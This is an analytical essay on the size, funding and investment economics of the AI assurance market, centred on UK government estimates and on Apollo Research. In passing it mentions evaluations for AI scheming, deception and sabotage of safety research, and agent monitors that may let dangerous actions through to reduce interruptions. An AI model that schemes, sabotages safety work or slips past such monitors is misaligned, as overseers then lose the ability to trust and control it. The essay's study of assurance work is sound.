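The UK government has covered the field in two separate market studies. Its science and technology department, DSIT, published one on AI assurance in November 2024. The same month, it commissioned another on software and AI cyber security, which became Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*. A company that tests chatbots by attacking them could reasonably appear in both, so adding the two totals could count it twice.

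A lot of assurance work never reaches the market. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed officials and suppliers for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* and found that Britain's national security organisations mostly assure their AI in-house. These organisations adopted AI early, when there were few outside firms to hire. Police forces, by contrast, outsourced the testing of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company.

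Measuring the market by revenue would count that subcontract twice. Suppose the police paid the laboratory £100,000 and the laboratory passed £60,000 of it to the company. The laboratory's and company's revenues would add up to £160,000 for one job. Gross value added (GVA) avoids this by subtracting what each firm buys from others. The laboratory would add at most £40,000 and the company at most £60,000, for a total of at most £100,000.

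### The UK government's estimate

The most detailed public estimate of any national market is in DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). It puts the number of firms supplying AI assurance in the UK at 524, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of GVA. The firms fall into four groups:

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, for which assurance is one business among several | 182 |
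| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that adopt AI and assure it in-house | 33 |

DSIT left out nonprofits and universities because they don't provide commercial services. Its method would therefore exclude METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which was among the most thorough pieces of work in the field.

Frontier Economics, a consultancy, did the economic analysis. An award notice that appears to be for this study, on the UK's register of public contracts, lists a price of £159,725 and a period from late November 2023 to March 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2023). Karner and colleagues date the finished analysis to May 2024, so the "2024" figure describes the market as researchers could see it early that year. The figure is old by AI standards, but the trade body techUK was still quoting it in *One year on*, its page for an event in November 2026.

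The difficult step in any such study is deciding how much of each firm's output is assurance. Nearly all of a specialist's output is, but a developer that employs 500 people, some of whom test models for part of the week, will rarely have a figure. Some of the results suggest that the data are rough. DSIT could place London's share of suppliers only between 47% and 69%. It also found that specialists and AI developers employ 96% of the assurance workforce. That would leave the other 215 firms, which should include the large consultancies, with about 500 assurance staff between them, or fewer than three each on average. Perhaps most of them had barely started assurance work in early 2024.

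Specialists accounted for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion, an average of £4.3 million per company. Since DSIT describes them as mostly very small or medium-sized, a few larger companies probably make up much of their £0.36 billion.

The number of specialists had risen from 17 in a government study of the whole AI sector in 2023, which DSIT reads as significant growth. Some of the growth must be real, but researchers looking specifically for assurance companies will also find more of them than researchers surveying the whole sector.

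£0.36 billion is a better starting point for the narrow definition than £1.01 billion, because AI developers are the largest group of suppliers and a developer that tests its own system isn't independent. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. Even £0.36 billion is a rough guide, because it includes the advice, training and software that specialists sell, and leaves out audits by diversified firms.

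The headline UK figure measures gross value added (GVA), but readers often mistake it for revenue. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), for example, reports it as "estimated revenues of just over £1bn". Revenue would be higher than GVA, possibly much higher for firms that spend heavily on computing. The error matters most when someone compares the UK figure with a global forecast, which usually measures revenue.

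### Why the forecasts for 2035 differ

DSIT has published two forecasts for the UK market in 2035, £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, they imply yearly growth of

(6.53 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 18%

and

(18.8 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 30%.

At 18% annual growth the market doubles about every four years, and at 30% about every 2.6 years. Over eleven years, the difference in growth rates makes the second forecast almost three times as large as the first.

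The lower forecast, £6.53 billion, extends the growth rate of the previous five years. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* says the market could reach that size even if many of the current barriers persist. It names four barriers: buyers can't judge quality, some of the benefit goes to people who don't pay, nobody knows how the AI market will develop, and firms fail to coordinate. The minister's foreword to DSIT's study uses the same figure as a reason to remove the barriers, saying the market could exceed it "if action is taken".

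The higher forecast came ten months later, in the roadmap, and assumes that Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread use of AI. The government that set out to remove those barriers left office in 2026. DSIT doesn't show its calculation in the roadmap, which puts the market at "over £18.8 billion". The minister's statement to Parliament on the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), instead says "as much as £18.8 billion". The minister's wording makes more sense, because a forecast that depends on removing the barriers is better treated as an upper estimate.

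The lower forecast is easier to defend, but five years of growth from a very small base is weak evidence about the next eleven years. DSIT is also unsure of current demand. It estimates that possible spending exceeds the market's current turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion.

DSIT also has an interest in a large figure, because the programme behind the study aims to develop a "globally leading UK AI assurance ecosystem", according to the contract notice. The count may still be right, and Frontier's finding that the market is below its potential is hardly flattering. But DSIT's interest helps explain why it would include 225 AI developers in a market whose selling point is independence. The same foreword values the UK's mature cyber-security assurance sector at nearly £4 billion, only four times the figure for AI assurance.

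### Global forecasts and the people who make them

Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco investment firm, forecasts in its *AI Assurance Technology* report that the AI assurance market will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, or 109% a year. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) describe the forecast in *Assuring growth*, which proposes that the UK government spend £60 million on the sector.

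The definition is very broad. Juniper includes five areas: technologies for aligning AI with its developers' goals, security for AI systems and hardware, auditing tools, risk-management tools, and ways to authenticate AI-generated content and AI agents. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways give examples such as tamper-proof cases for chips, AI firewalls and content moderation. Many of these technologies barely exist yet, which the two writers see as a reason to expect growth.

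Two analyst firms have estimated the size of the security segment alone. Gartner (2026) expects the market for securing AI to grow 68.7% in a year to almost $4.8 billion in 2027, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026, and to reach almost $7.7 billion in 2028. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* describes a Dell'Oro Group forecast that a similar market, with nearly 60 vendors, will grow from virtually nothing to almost $8 billion by 2030. Gartner expects the market to reach nearly that size two years earlier, and the firms disagree about whether it already exists, presumably because they define it differently.

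| Forecast | What it counts | Implied yearly growth | The forecaster's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and Frontier Economics: £6.53 billion in 2035 | UK assurance firms, in GVA | 18% | DSIT wants the sector to grow and paid Frontier for the analysis |
| DSIT: £18.8 billion in 2035 | The same, if barriers to AI adoption fall | 30% | DSIT was presenting a policy to remove the barriers |
| Juniper Ventures: $276 billion in 2030 | Five areas of AI assurance technology, worldwide | 109% | Juniper invests in the companies it counts |
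| Gartner: $7.7 billion in 2028 | Securing AI | About 65% from 2026 | Gartner sells research and conferences to technology buyers and vendors |
| Dell'Oro: almost $8 billion in 2030 | AI systems security | Undefined, since it starts near zero | Dell'Oro sells market research to the industry it measures |

Juniper's forecast fits badly with the others. If its market had grown smoothly, it would have reached about $14.5 billion in 2026. Gartner's figure for security that year is $2.8 billion, so the other four areas would have needed combined sales of nearly $12 billion. Juniper's total would also be 69% of the $400 billion that Dell'Oro thinks businesses could spend on AI in 2030. Juniper's definition includes some things that those businesses would not buy themselves, such as hardware for AI developers, but it is hard to believe that checking and protecting AI will cost two thirds as much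 as AI itself.

Others have nevertheless repeated the forecast. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways calculated that if the UK kept its 8.5% share of the global cyber-security market, its companies could earn almost $24 billion, or £18 billion, in 2030. Their figure is close to DSIT's £18.8 billion but does not support it, because it measures revenue, for a different set of products, five years earlier. In 2026 Karner and colleagues repeated the $276 billion figure with the words "modelling has suggested" and a reference to *Assuring growth*. They do not mention in the text that the modelling came from a venture fund with investments in the sector.

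### Frontier audits from the bottom up

For audits of frontier developers alone, it is more informative to count the customers. The following estimate is hypothetical. Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on outside audits:

10 × $5 million = $50 million.

Five million dollars could pay for twelve specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, and leave $1.4 million for computing. That computing budget is three and a half times what METR used in its six-day investigation at OpenAI, so it would cover a serious but not lavish programme of work.

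Both numbers could easily be wrong:

| Developers that buy audits | At $1 million a year each | At $5 million | At $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | $25 million | $100 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| 20 | $20 million | $100 million | $400 million |

The number of potential customers is fairly small. Six companies signed the White House accord, and only a handful in the world meet the Illinois thresholds for computing and revenue. How much each will spend is much less certain. A company that wants to satisfy the accord cheaply might spend less than $1 million on a narrow review of its controls. One that keeps a team of evaluators in its offices all year and has them examine every major model could easily spend $20 million. METR and the government institutes do some of this work for free, which leaves less revenue for assurance firms.

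Even the largest figure in the table, $400 million, is about 0.15% of Juniper's forecast. A $50 million market could support one successful company, but not several successful venture-backed competitors. Investors who put large sums into evaluation firms are therefore counting on other products or on other customers, such as banks, software companies and governments.

### Who invests

Juniper Ventures is the clearest example of a specialist investor. It launched its first fund in 2024 and invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. DNV worked with Juniper for six months and then committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund.

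The second fund's first three investments show how broadly Juniper uses the term. Apollo Research does independent assessment, testing models for deceptive or manipulative behaviour. Alien Labs develops ways to verify the identity of people and AI agents, and Workshop Labs builds private AI environments for customers with sensitive data. These two companies' products may make AI safer to use, but neither company mainly assesses other people's systems.

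Other specialists are small or work partly through grants. Halcyon pairs a nonprofit grant-maker with a venture fund. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, which makes first investments of $100,000 and coaches founders (McKay, *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*). People in this field often hold several roles. MATS's *Juniper Ventures* page lists Esben Kran as a Juniper partner. He also founded an accelerator for AI safety start-ups and a research organisation whose board he now chairs.

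Philanthropy and industry grants pay for work that customers won't yet buy. METR depends on donations. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, an average of over $450,000 each. The average grant is more than four times Ralston's first cheque, and recipients give up no shares. Apollo Research, which has also raised venture capital, received one of these grants for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. The Forum's members include frontier developers, the companies that evaluators such as Apollo test.

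Governments have invested modest sums. The UK announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in 2025, and DSIT said the market offered weak incentives to invest in new assurance methods. According to techUK, the National Physical Laboratory now leads a Centre for AI Measurement meant to deliver the fund's aims.

General venture firms invest much larger sums, and many of the investors come from cyber security. Redpoint Ventures led JetStream's $34 million seed round, which included money from the chief executives of the security companies CrowdStrike and Wiz. Redpoint and Sequoia Capital had earlier led Irregular's $80 million funding, and the Wiz chief executive also invested in Irregular. These investors have seen businesses grow large by selling protection to corporate technology departments, which may explain why they favour products paid for from the same budget.

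Strategic investors want something besides a financial return. DNV made its commitment as part of a wider plan to invest in AI assurance, and the fund gives it an early look at companies whose methods it could use. In 2025 Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, invested in Goodfire, which studies models like Anthropic's. Mozilla Ventures, the browser maker's investment arm, backs trail, which sells AI governance software, and Galtea, which builds evaluations for AI agents. Large firms can also gain expertise by buying companies. By mid-2024 Deloitte had acquired Gryphon Scientific, which tested models for chemical and biological dangers on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic.

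### Rounds and acquisitions in 2025 and 2026

Large announced deals have gone mostly to companies outside the narrow definition.

| Date | Company | Deal | Main business | Narrow definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Goodfire | $50 million, led by Menlo Ventures | Interpretability | No |
| May 2025 | LMArena | $100 million, led by Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments | Model rankings | No |
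| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 agreed to buy it for $180 million | AI security | No |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Check Point agreed to buy it | AI security | No |
| September 2025 | Irregular | $80 million, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures | Security tests of frontier models | Yes, for its tests |
| January 2026 | LMArena | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.7 billion | Model rankings | No |
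| February 2026 | Goodfire | $150 million | Interpretability | No |
| March 2026 | JetStream | $34 million, led by Redpoint Ventures | Governance software | No |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI agreed to buy it | Tools for developers to test their own AI applications | No |
| August 2026 | Alice | $140 million, led by Apax Digital | Red-teaming | Partly |
| September 2026 | AI Score | $5.4 million | Governance software | No |

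The funding rounds in the table add up to about $709 million. Irregular accounts for 11% of that, and Irregular and Alice together account for 31%. These percentages would change if the table covered different deals. For instance, including technical verification would add &Truth's $70 million, and including insurance would add the $15 million that AIUC raised in 2025. The table also leaves out failed rounds, because companies don't announce them.

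Alice is the hardest to classify. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reports that its testers attack models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere. This is the most direct kind of outside assessment, but it counts as assurance only if the results reach people outside the developer. Dina also reports that the company's valuation is in dispute, so the $140 million is a better guide to investors' interest than any valuation. It is nearly three times the hypothetical $50 million annual market for frontier audits.

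The UK start-up AI Score raised a much smaller sum, $5.4 million, to develop and sell tools that companies use to manage their AI agents, according to Tech.eu's *UK startup AI Score raises $5.4M* (2026). Rounds of this size are easy to miss, so a table of large deals will understate the number of small governance companies.

Start-up funding databases can be misleading. NeuronFeed's *Juniper Ventures* page lists Juniper as an investor in Goodfire's 2026 round and credits it with $150 million of "deal flow". That was the size of the whole round, sixty times DNV's commitment to Juniper's second fund, and the page doesn't give Juniper's share. It also lists Goodfire as Juniper's only investment, although DNV names three others.

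The three companies that found buyers sold security software or testing tools, and none was an audit firm. F5 and Check Point sell network security and could add AI protection to what their customers already buy. OpenAI bought a testing tool that many developers used on their own applications. These sales are somewhat encouraging for investors in security software or testing tools. They provide little evidence, however, that anybody would pay a high price for a firm whose main product is its independent opinion, especially since a tester owned by an AI developer is no longer a third party when it tests that developer's models.

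## How an investor judges an assurance company

A firm can do excellent assurance work and still be a bad investment. Anyone who buys shares in one is betting on five premises:

- Customers will pay for the work.
- Independent firms can win it from consultancies, nonprofits and governments that test for free.
- Revenue can grow faster than the number of experts.
- Buyers prefer rigorous work to cheaper, weaker work.
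- Investors can eventually sell their shares without ending the firm's independence.

An investor who wants both a profit and a real assurance company needs all five conditions to hold. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

### The numbers investors ask for

Investors pay most for recurring revenue, which customers have agreed to pay every year, usually as subscriptions. An evaluator that tests each new model from the same developer has repeat business, but investors will rely on that income less because the developer decides each time whether to hire the evaluator again.

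Retention measures how much of last year's business a firm keeps. Suppose ten customers each pay $100,000. The next year one leaves, two raise their spending to $150,000 and seven stay the same. The firm has kept 90% of its customers and 100% of its revenue. An investor should ask for both figures, because growth in a few accounts can hide a steady loss of customers.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the work. For an evaluator, these costs are mainly expert staff and computing, so the margin can depend on who pays for the computing. METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits in its six-day investigation at OpenAI. If a company charged $500,000 for a similar job and spent $200,000 on staff, its gross margin would be 60% with free credits. If it had to buy the computing itself, it would lose $100,000.

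The following example is hypothetical. Two firms each have $10 million in revenue, and a buyer will pay ten times gross profit for either.

| | Services firm | Software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 million | $10 million |
| Gross margin | 35% | 75% |
| Gross profit | $3.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Value at ten times gross profit | $35 million | $75 million |
| Value after losing half the revenue, if direct costs also halve | $17.5 million | $37.5 million |
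| Yearly gross profit after the loss, if direct costs stay the same | −$1.5 million | $2.5 million |

The multiple of ten is only illustrative. Buyers would probably pay a higher multiple for the software firm because its subscriptions renew and it can add customers without hiring many people.

The last two rows show the effect of customer concentration, the share of revenue that comes from the largest clients. Here each firm has lost a client that supplied half its revenue. If direct costs halve too, both firms lose half their value. But most of the services firm's $6.5 million of direct costs is salaries. Until it finds other work for its experts or lays them off, its direct costs stay at $6.5 million a year while its revenue is only $5 million.

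A careful buyer would lower its offer before the client left. With a 30% chance of losing the client, the services firm's expected value is

0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 17.5 ≈ $29.8 million.

Evaluators of frontier models can hardly avoid this risk, because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that worked equally for all six signatories of the White House accord would still get a sixth of its revenue from each.

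### Apollo Research's move from nonprofit to company

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning they secretly pursue their own goals while appearing to do what their developers want. It started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends its legal status to a new project.

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) lists its sources of income as foundations, individual donors, and commercial contracts with governments and AI companies. Apollo had enough money for nine months on average. Its leaders spent so much time raising funds that their technical work and management suffered. They wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries" and were looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums year after year.

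On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with shareholders whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. It had seen fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The change came with several terms:

- The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price that an outside valuation firm had assessed. Without such a payment, shareholders would have received for free what donors had paid for.
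- The venture firm 50Y led a seed round, an early sale of shares. Juniper Ventures, the specialist assurance investor, took part along with several others. Investors offered more than Apollo accepted, but the announcement gives neither the amount raised nor the valuation.
- Apollo reserved some board seats for directors who may put its mission ahead of other considerations.
- Donors would continue to pay for part of its governance work and research. Apollo had not settled the details of the old nonprofit's future, but intended to spend the remaining funds on its mission.

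Four weeks later, Apollo introduced Watcher, a monitoring product for AI agents, with the networking company Tailscale. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Watcher checks a coding agent's actions before they run, blocks risky ones and gives a reason, and keeps a record for the customer's security team. For example, it can stop an agent from making an unrequested change to a live system.

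Apollo's research has also moved away from testing individual models. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* ranks evaluations second among its scheming research priorities, after the study of how scheming arises in training, partly because tests of today's models cannot predict how the next generation will behave.

An investor in Apollo therefore owns part of an evaluation service, a software product and a research group that still relies partly on donations. The software is the easiest to value by the measures above. The quality of the service and the software may depend on the research, but the research adds nothing directly to gross profit.

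### Will customers pay?

Apollo Research found paying customers early. According to *About Apollo*, what is now the UK's AI Security Institute contracted it to develop tests for deception, and by 2025 it was running evaluations for all the major AI labs. Apollo generally asks for fair market value, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). This shows that developers and governments will pay for specialist evaluation, but there are few such customers.

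Watcher has far more potential customers, since any company that uses coding agents could want it. Apollo Research reports that it monitors "trillions of agent tokens a month" for fast-growing software companies and multinationals. But according to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, anyone can now use the product for free, and the company invites teams that want to host it themselves to get in touch. An investor therefore can't infer revenue from the token volume.

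Use of the free version may cost Apollo money, because Apollo's own cloud grades the agent's actions. If grading cost ten cents per million tokens, every trillion tokens would cost Apollo $100,000. A free product can still be a sensible way to find customers, but an investor needs to know how many free users go on to pay and how many of those renew.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, takes an optimistic view of demand. He compares AI safety with IT security, which he puts at 5–10% of the IT market, and expects that as AI takes over more of the economy, the people overseeing it will need tools of similar value. The comparison is reasonable for monitoring, because companies already pay to protect their own computers. It is weaker for independent audits, because a customer can buy a lot of protection without asking for an outside opinion.

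DNV, the Norwegian certification company, is more cautious about timing. Its *Investment thematics* groups AI assurance with quantum computing and space as fields that might create new business after 2030. In these fields, DNV looks for start-ups with breakthrough technology and fewer than ten employees. For its established businesses, it looks for companies with proven products and 20 to 50 employees.

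Investors should also ask how much of a firm's forecast depends on future law. When DNV launched a "Trust in AI" fund in 2024, the head of its venture arm expected the EU's AI Act to increase demand significantly. The EU has since postponed the duties for most high-risk systems by 16 months. A start-up spending $300,000 a month while it waited for those customers would need another $4.8 million to survive the delay. A safer forecast counts only customers who would buy without the law and treats demand from any new mandate as extra.

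### Can independent firms win the work?

Specialists have done well where the work needs unusual research skills. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors to work inside the company. Two are companies, two are nonprofits, and none is a large consultancy. Anthropic, however, works with the consultancy Accenture as well as METR.

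Nonprofits are harder to compete with on price. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce will accept no payment for its six weeks of work, though OpenAI will cover the computing and provide equipment and desks. METR also declines fees. A company can't undercut them, so it has to offer different skills or more people. It may well be able to, because a nonprofit can do only as much unpaid work as its donors will fund. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI involves six people for four months, compared with Transluce's six weeks.

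Governments compete with evaluators too. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests that the institute developed and used in a collaboration with Anthropic. This work is very close to the speciality of Apollo, which the institute once hired to develop tests. A government can be a good first customer for an evaluator and later do the same work itself.

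All these evaluators depend on access to models they don't own. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of limiting the pilot to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, the dispute shows how vulnerable an evaluator is to the way a client interprets their agreement. An investor should ask what access the contracts guarantee, for how long, and whether the client must still pay if it withdraws that access.

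An evaluator is less vulnerable if it has relationships with several developers, as Apollo does. Apollo's independence also helps, because a developer is unlikely to show unreleased models to a company that a rival owns.

### Can revenue grow faster than staff?

Evaluators can work quickly once they have built their tests. Apollo Research assessed a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in three days, using six simulated environments. But tests become less informative as models improve. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored close to the maximum on Apollo's suite of sabotage tasks, which made Apollo less confident that it knew the limits of the model's abilities.

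An assurance company's margin depends partly on how many paid evaluations it can run before a set of tests becomes outdated. For example, a set that costs $1 million to build adds $50,000 to the cost of each evaluation if it lasts for 20, but $200,000 if models outgrow it after five. A firm may record the cost of building tests as research instead of a direct cost, which makes its gross margin overstate how profitable its evaluations are.

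AI could do more of the work of building evaluations. Hobbhahn wrote in January 2026 that automated systems for evaluation, monitoring and red-teaming still needed too much human help, but he expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. If he is right, an evaluator could grow without hiring as many experts, but its large computing bill might keep its gross margin from rising much.

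Software like Watcher avoids some, but not all, of these problems because Apollo can offer the same product to thousands of engineers. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* lists a post for a "forward deployed engineer", someone who works directly with customers to fit software to their systems. Suppose the software firm in the hypothetical above had left six such engineers, at $300,000 each, out of its direct costs. Including them would lower its gross margin from 75% to 57% and its value from $75 million to $57 million.

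Investors can check whether an assurance company sells software or expert hours by comparing its revenue growth over several years with growth in the number of people who deliver the work. If both double, the firm is selling expert hours, even if it calls itself a software company.

### Do buyers reward rigour?

OpenAI says in its guidance on third-party evaluations that the most useful reports specify which claim the test addresses and give evidence that the result is valid. But this is only a stated preference, and an investor would learn more from finding out whether strict evaluators charge higher prices, or whether clients hire them again after an unfavourable report.

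An investor's judgment of an assurance company depends heavily on who suffers if its work is poor. A company that buys a monitor to protect its own code bears the loss if the monitor misses an attack, so it has good reason to want one that works. A vendor that needs a certificate to satisfy a purchasing department loses little if the checks behind it are shallow, at least until something goes wrong.

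Even a company buying a monitor for its own protection may reward fewer interruptions rather than better security, because it notices every interruption but may never learn what the monitor missed. When Apollo announced the free version of Watcher, it noted that coding agents can take hundreds of actions a minute. At 200 a minute, a monitor that wrongly blocked one action in 1,000 would interrupt an engineer 12 times an hour. Apollo also cited a survey in which 80% of developers admitted bypassing their employers' security policies for AI code. A supplier can reduce interruptions by making its monitor more accurate or by letting more dangerous actions through.

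Brundage and colleagues don't expect the market to solve this alone. They worry that frontier auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also ask investors, among others, to fund public analysis of the quality of auditors' work. That would help strict firms, because buyers could see what the higher price buys.

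Outside security products and a few expert clients, this premise is the weakest of the five. An investor could still make money even if it doesn't hold, by backing a firm that sells many undemanding certificates. Such a firm might score well on revenue, retention and gross margin, so an investor can't use those measures to judge whether its assurance is worth anything.

### Selling the shares without losing independence

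Venture funds have to return money to their own investors, usually after about ten years, so they need someone to buy their shares. Across all its fields, DNV's venture arm had listed 32 investments and three exits by April 2025. Many of those investments were only a few years old, but assurance start-ups still shouldn't count on a quick sale.

The highest bidder for an assurance company may be an AI developer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire. OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The price would have been at least $5 billion, or 25 times the $200 million that Goodfire raised in its two large rounds of 2025 and 2026.

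Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. It then became one of OpenAI's four assessors. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The episode is more encouraging about the value of the technology than about the value of independent opinions, since OpenAI appears to have wanted help with its own models.

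A developer may be willing to buy an evaluator for its staff and technology, even if rival developers then stop giving the evaluator access. Investors would profit from a sale that left the public with one fewer assessor.

Apollo doesn't accept investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A full sale to OpenAI would defeat the purpose of that rule, so Apollo can't sell to the bidders with the most money as long as it keeps the rule.

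Other exits do less damage. A security company could buy a monitoring product, as F5 and Check Point did with similar software. Apollo might be able to sell Watcher and keep its evaluators independent because it has a separate product team, although the two groups share research. A certification or accounting firm could buy an evaluator and keep it independent of AI developers, as long as the buyer didn't also advise the companies it assessed. A profitable services firm could slowly buy back its investors' shares, but few venture funds would wait for that.

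A large firm could also list on the stock market. UL Solutions did so in 2024, while a related nonprofit kept voting control. The company had been testing products for more than a century by then, so it is not a close model for a start-up.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

Some investors in AI assurance also want to reduce the risks from AI. Their second test is whether their money leads to safety work that would not otherwise happen. An investment in a very useful company fails this test if somebody else would have supplied the same money.

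A rough way to estimate the effect is

added safety work = money × chance that nobody else would supply it × share spent on safety work that others wouldn't do.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An investor puts $1 million into a popular funding round, where there is a 10% chance that nobody else would have supplied the money. The company spends 40% of it on safety work that others wouldn't do, and the rest on a product that a competitor would have built anyway. The investor has added an expected $40,000 of safety work. If the company had been struggling to raise money and that chance had been 90%, the same investment would have added an expected $360,000.

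A $1 million grant might do better. If there is a 50% chance that no other donor would step in, and 90% of the money goes to work that others wouldn't do, the grant would add an expected $450,000. But the donor never gets the money back, while an investor may recover it and use it again. An investor that accepts a lower return than it could earn elsewhere is paying the difference for the impact.

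Apollo's round was oversubscribed, so any one investor probably added little money that the company wouldn't have raised anyway. An investor could still have had an effect if whoever took their place would have cared less about safety research and pressed Apollo to drop it.

In the longer version of *The case for AGI safety products*, on the forum LessWrong, Hobbhahn argues that companies driven only by profit would build much worse safety products than founders who care about extreme risks. He also thinks mission-driven companies can set standards that others follow. His argument is plausible for products aimed at scheming, which few customers know to ask about. It is less plausible for software that stops agents leaking passwords, because customers already want that and large security companies are eager to sell it.

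Hobbhahn's case rests on the assumption that the market will reward the same improvements that make very advanced AI safer. For instance, if Apollo improves a monitor to catch ordinary mistakes, the monitor might also get better at catching a scheming model. He accepts that safety products would be a bad idea if this assumption were false, since a company could get "pulled sideways" towards short-term profit. An impact investor could therefore ask which of a company's product improvements have helped its safety research, and what it would stop doing if revenue fell.

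### Objections to investing for impact

A monitor that makes AI agents more reliable also makes them more useful. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay worried that this would make building AI models more profitable and so speed up the development of dangerous ones. They suggested asking whether an AI company that cared nothing about safety would have built the same product to make its models more capable.

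Hobbhahn replied that Apollo's monitors were very unlikely to advance the most capable models, because hundreds of people at AI companies already work on that full-time. He expected the main effect to be faster programming at other companies, with very small harms. This answers the worry about research well, but only partly addresses the worry about money. If customers buy more AI because monitors make it safe enough to use, some of the extra revenue will pay for training the next model. A single start-up probably adds very little, but the effect grows with the market, so investors who hope that safety products will become a huge market can't dismiss it so easily.

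Another objection is that investors may pay for reassuring labels that aren't backed by evidence of safety. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* includes audits, certificates and safety-linked insurance among the products that could reward safer models. These products can do so only if safer models get better results. A certificate that nearly everyone can pass gives developers no reason to improve, and it may lead customers to use AI where they would otherwise have been careful.

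Apollo Research, which works in this field, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators inside AI companies may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions. An investor can respond by requiring the firm it funds to publish its methods and limitations, including what a client refused to show it. This condition has to be in the investment agreement from the start, because a firm will find it harder to adopt strict standards once it has many customers who like its lenient ones.

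Investors who also own shares in AI developers have a more direct conflict of interest. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first major funding round and now backs Sequent, the formal verification start-up. If a fund owns $100 million of shares in a developer and $1 million of shares in an evaluator, a critical report that lowers the developer's value by 1% costs the fund as much as losing its entire stake in the evaluator.

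There are reasonable arguments for accepting investors who also own shares in an AI developer, on conditions such as public disclosure of their holdings and no board seat or access to unpublished findings. Such an investor also has a lot to lose if nobody finds a serious danger in the developer's models until it causes a disaster. A small shareholder usually can't influence a report and may not see it before publication. People who made money from AI companies are also among those most willing to fund safety work, so excluding them would leave less money for that work. Apollo's published rules stop staff with a financial interest in a developer from working on its evaluation, but they don't cover investors who own shares in both Apollo and the developer.

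### Venture capital, grants and forms of ownership

A firm's legal form and its source of funding are separate choices, since a public benefit corporation can take venture capital and a nonprofit can sell services.

| Arrangement | Advantage for assurance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company with venture capital | Can raise a lot of money quickly | Investors need a large sale or listing |
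| Public benefit company with venture capital | The same, and directors may weigh the mission against profit | Shareholders still hold most of the power |
| Nonprofit with grants | No shareholders to repay, and it can assess clients for free | Fundraising takes time and donors may leave |
| Company under a nonprofit's control | Can earn profits without a pending sale | Hard to raise venture capital |

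Venture capital suits software better than audits. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten assurance start-ups for 10% of the shares, and later rounds reduce its stakes to 6%. Eight of the start-ups fail. If the other two sell for $35 million each, the value of the services firm above, the fund gets back $4.2 million of its $10 million. To break even, the fund would need the two to sell for about $83 million each. A firm worth $35 million could therefore be an excellent business for the people who own and run it but still return too little to a venture fund.

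Donors can fund research that no customer would buy. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700, in addition to earlier support. At $300,000 per specialist, that would pay for about seven people for a year, only one more than Apollo's team for the OpenAI pilot. But Apollo's experience as a nonprofit shows the drawbacks of depending on donors, and Luthien, another AI safety organisation that decided to become a PBC, complained that grants move more slowly than its market. Luthien had also joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies.

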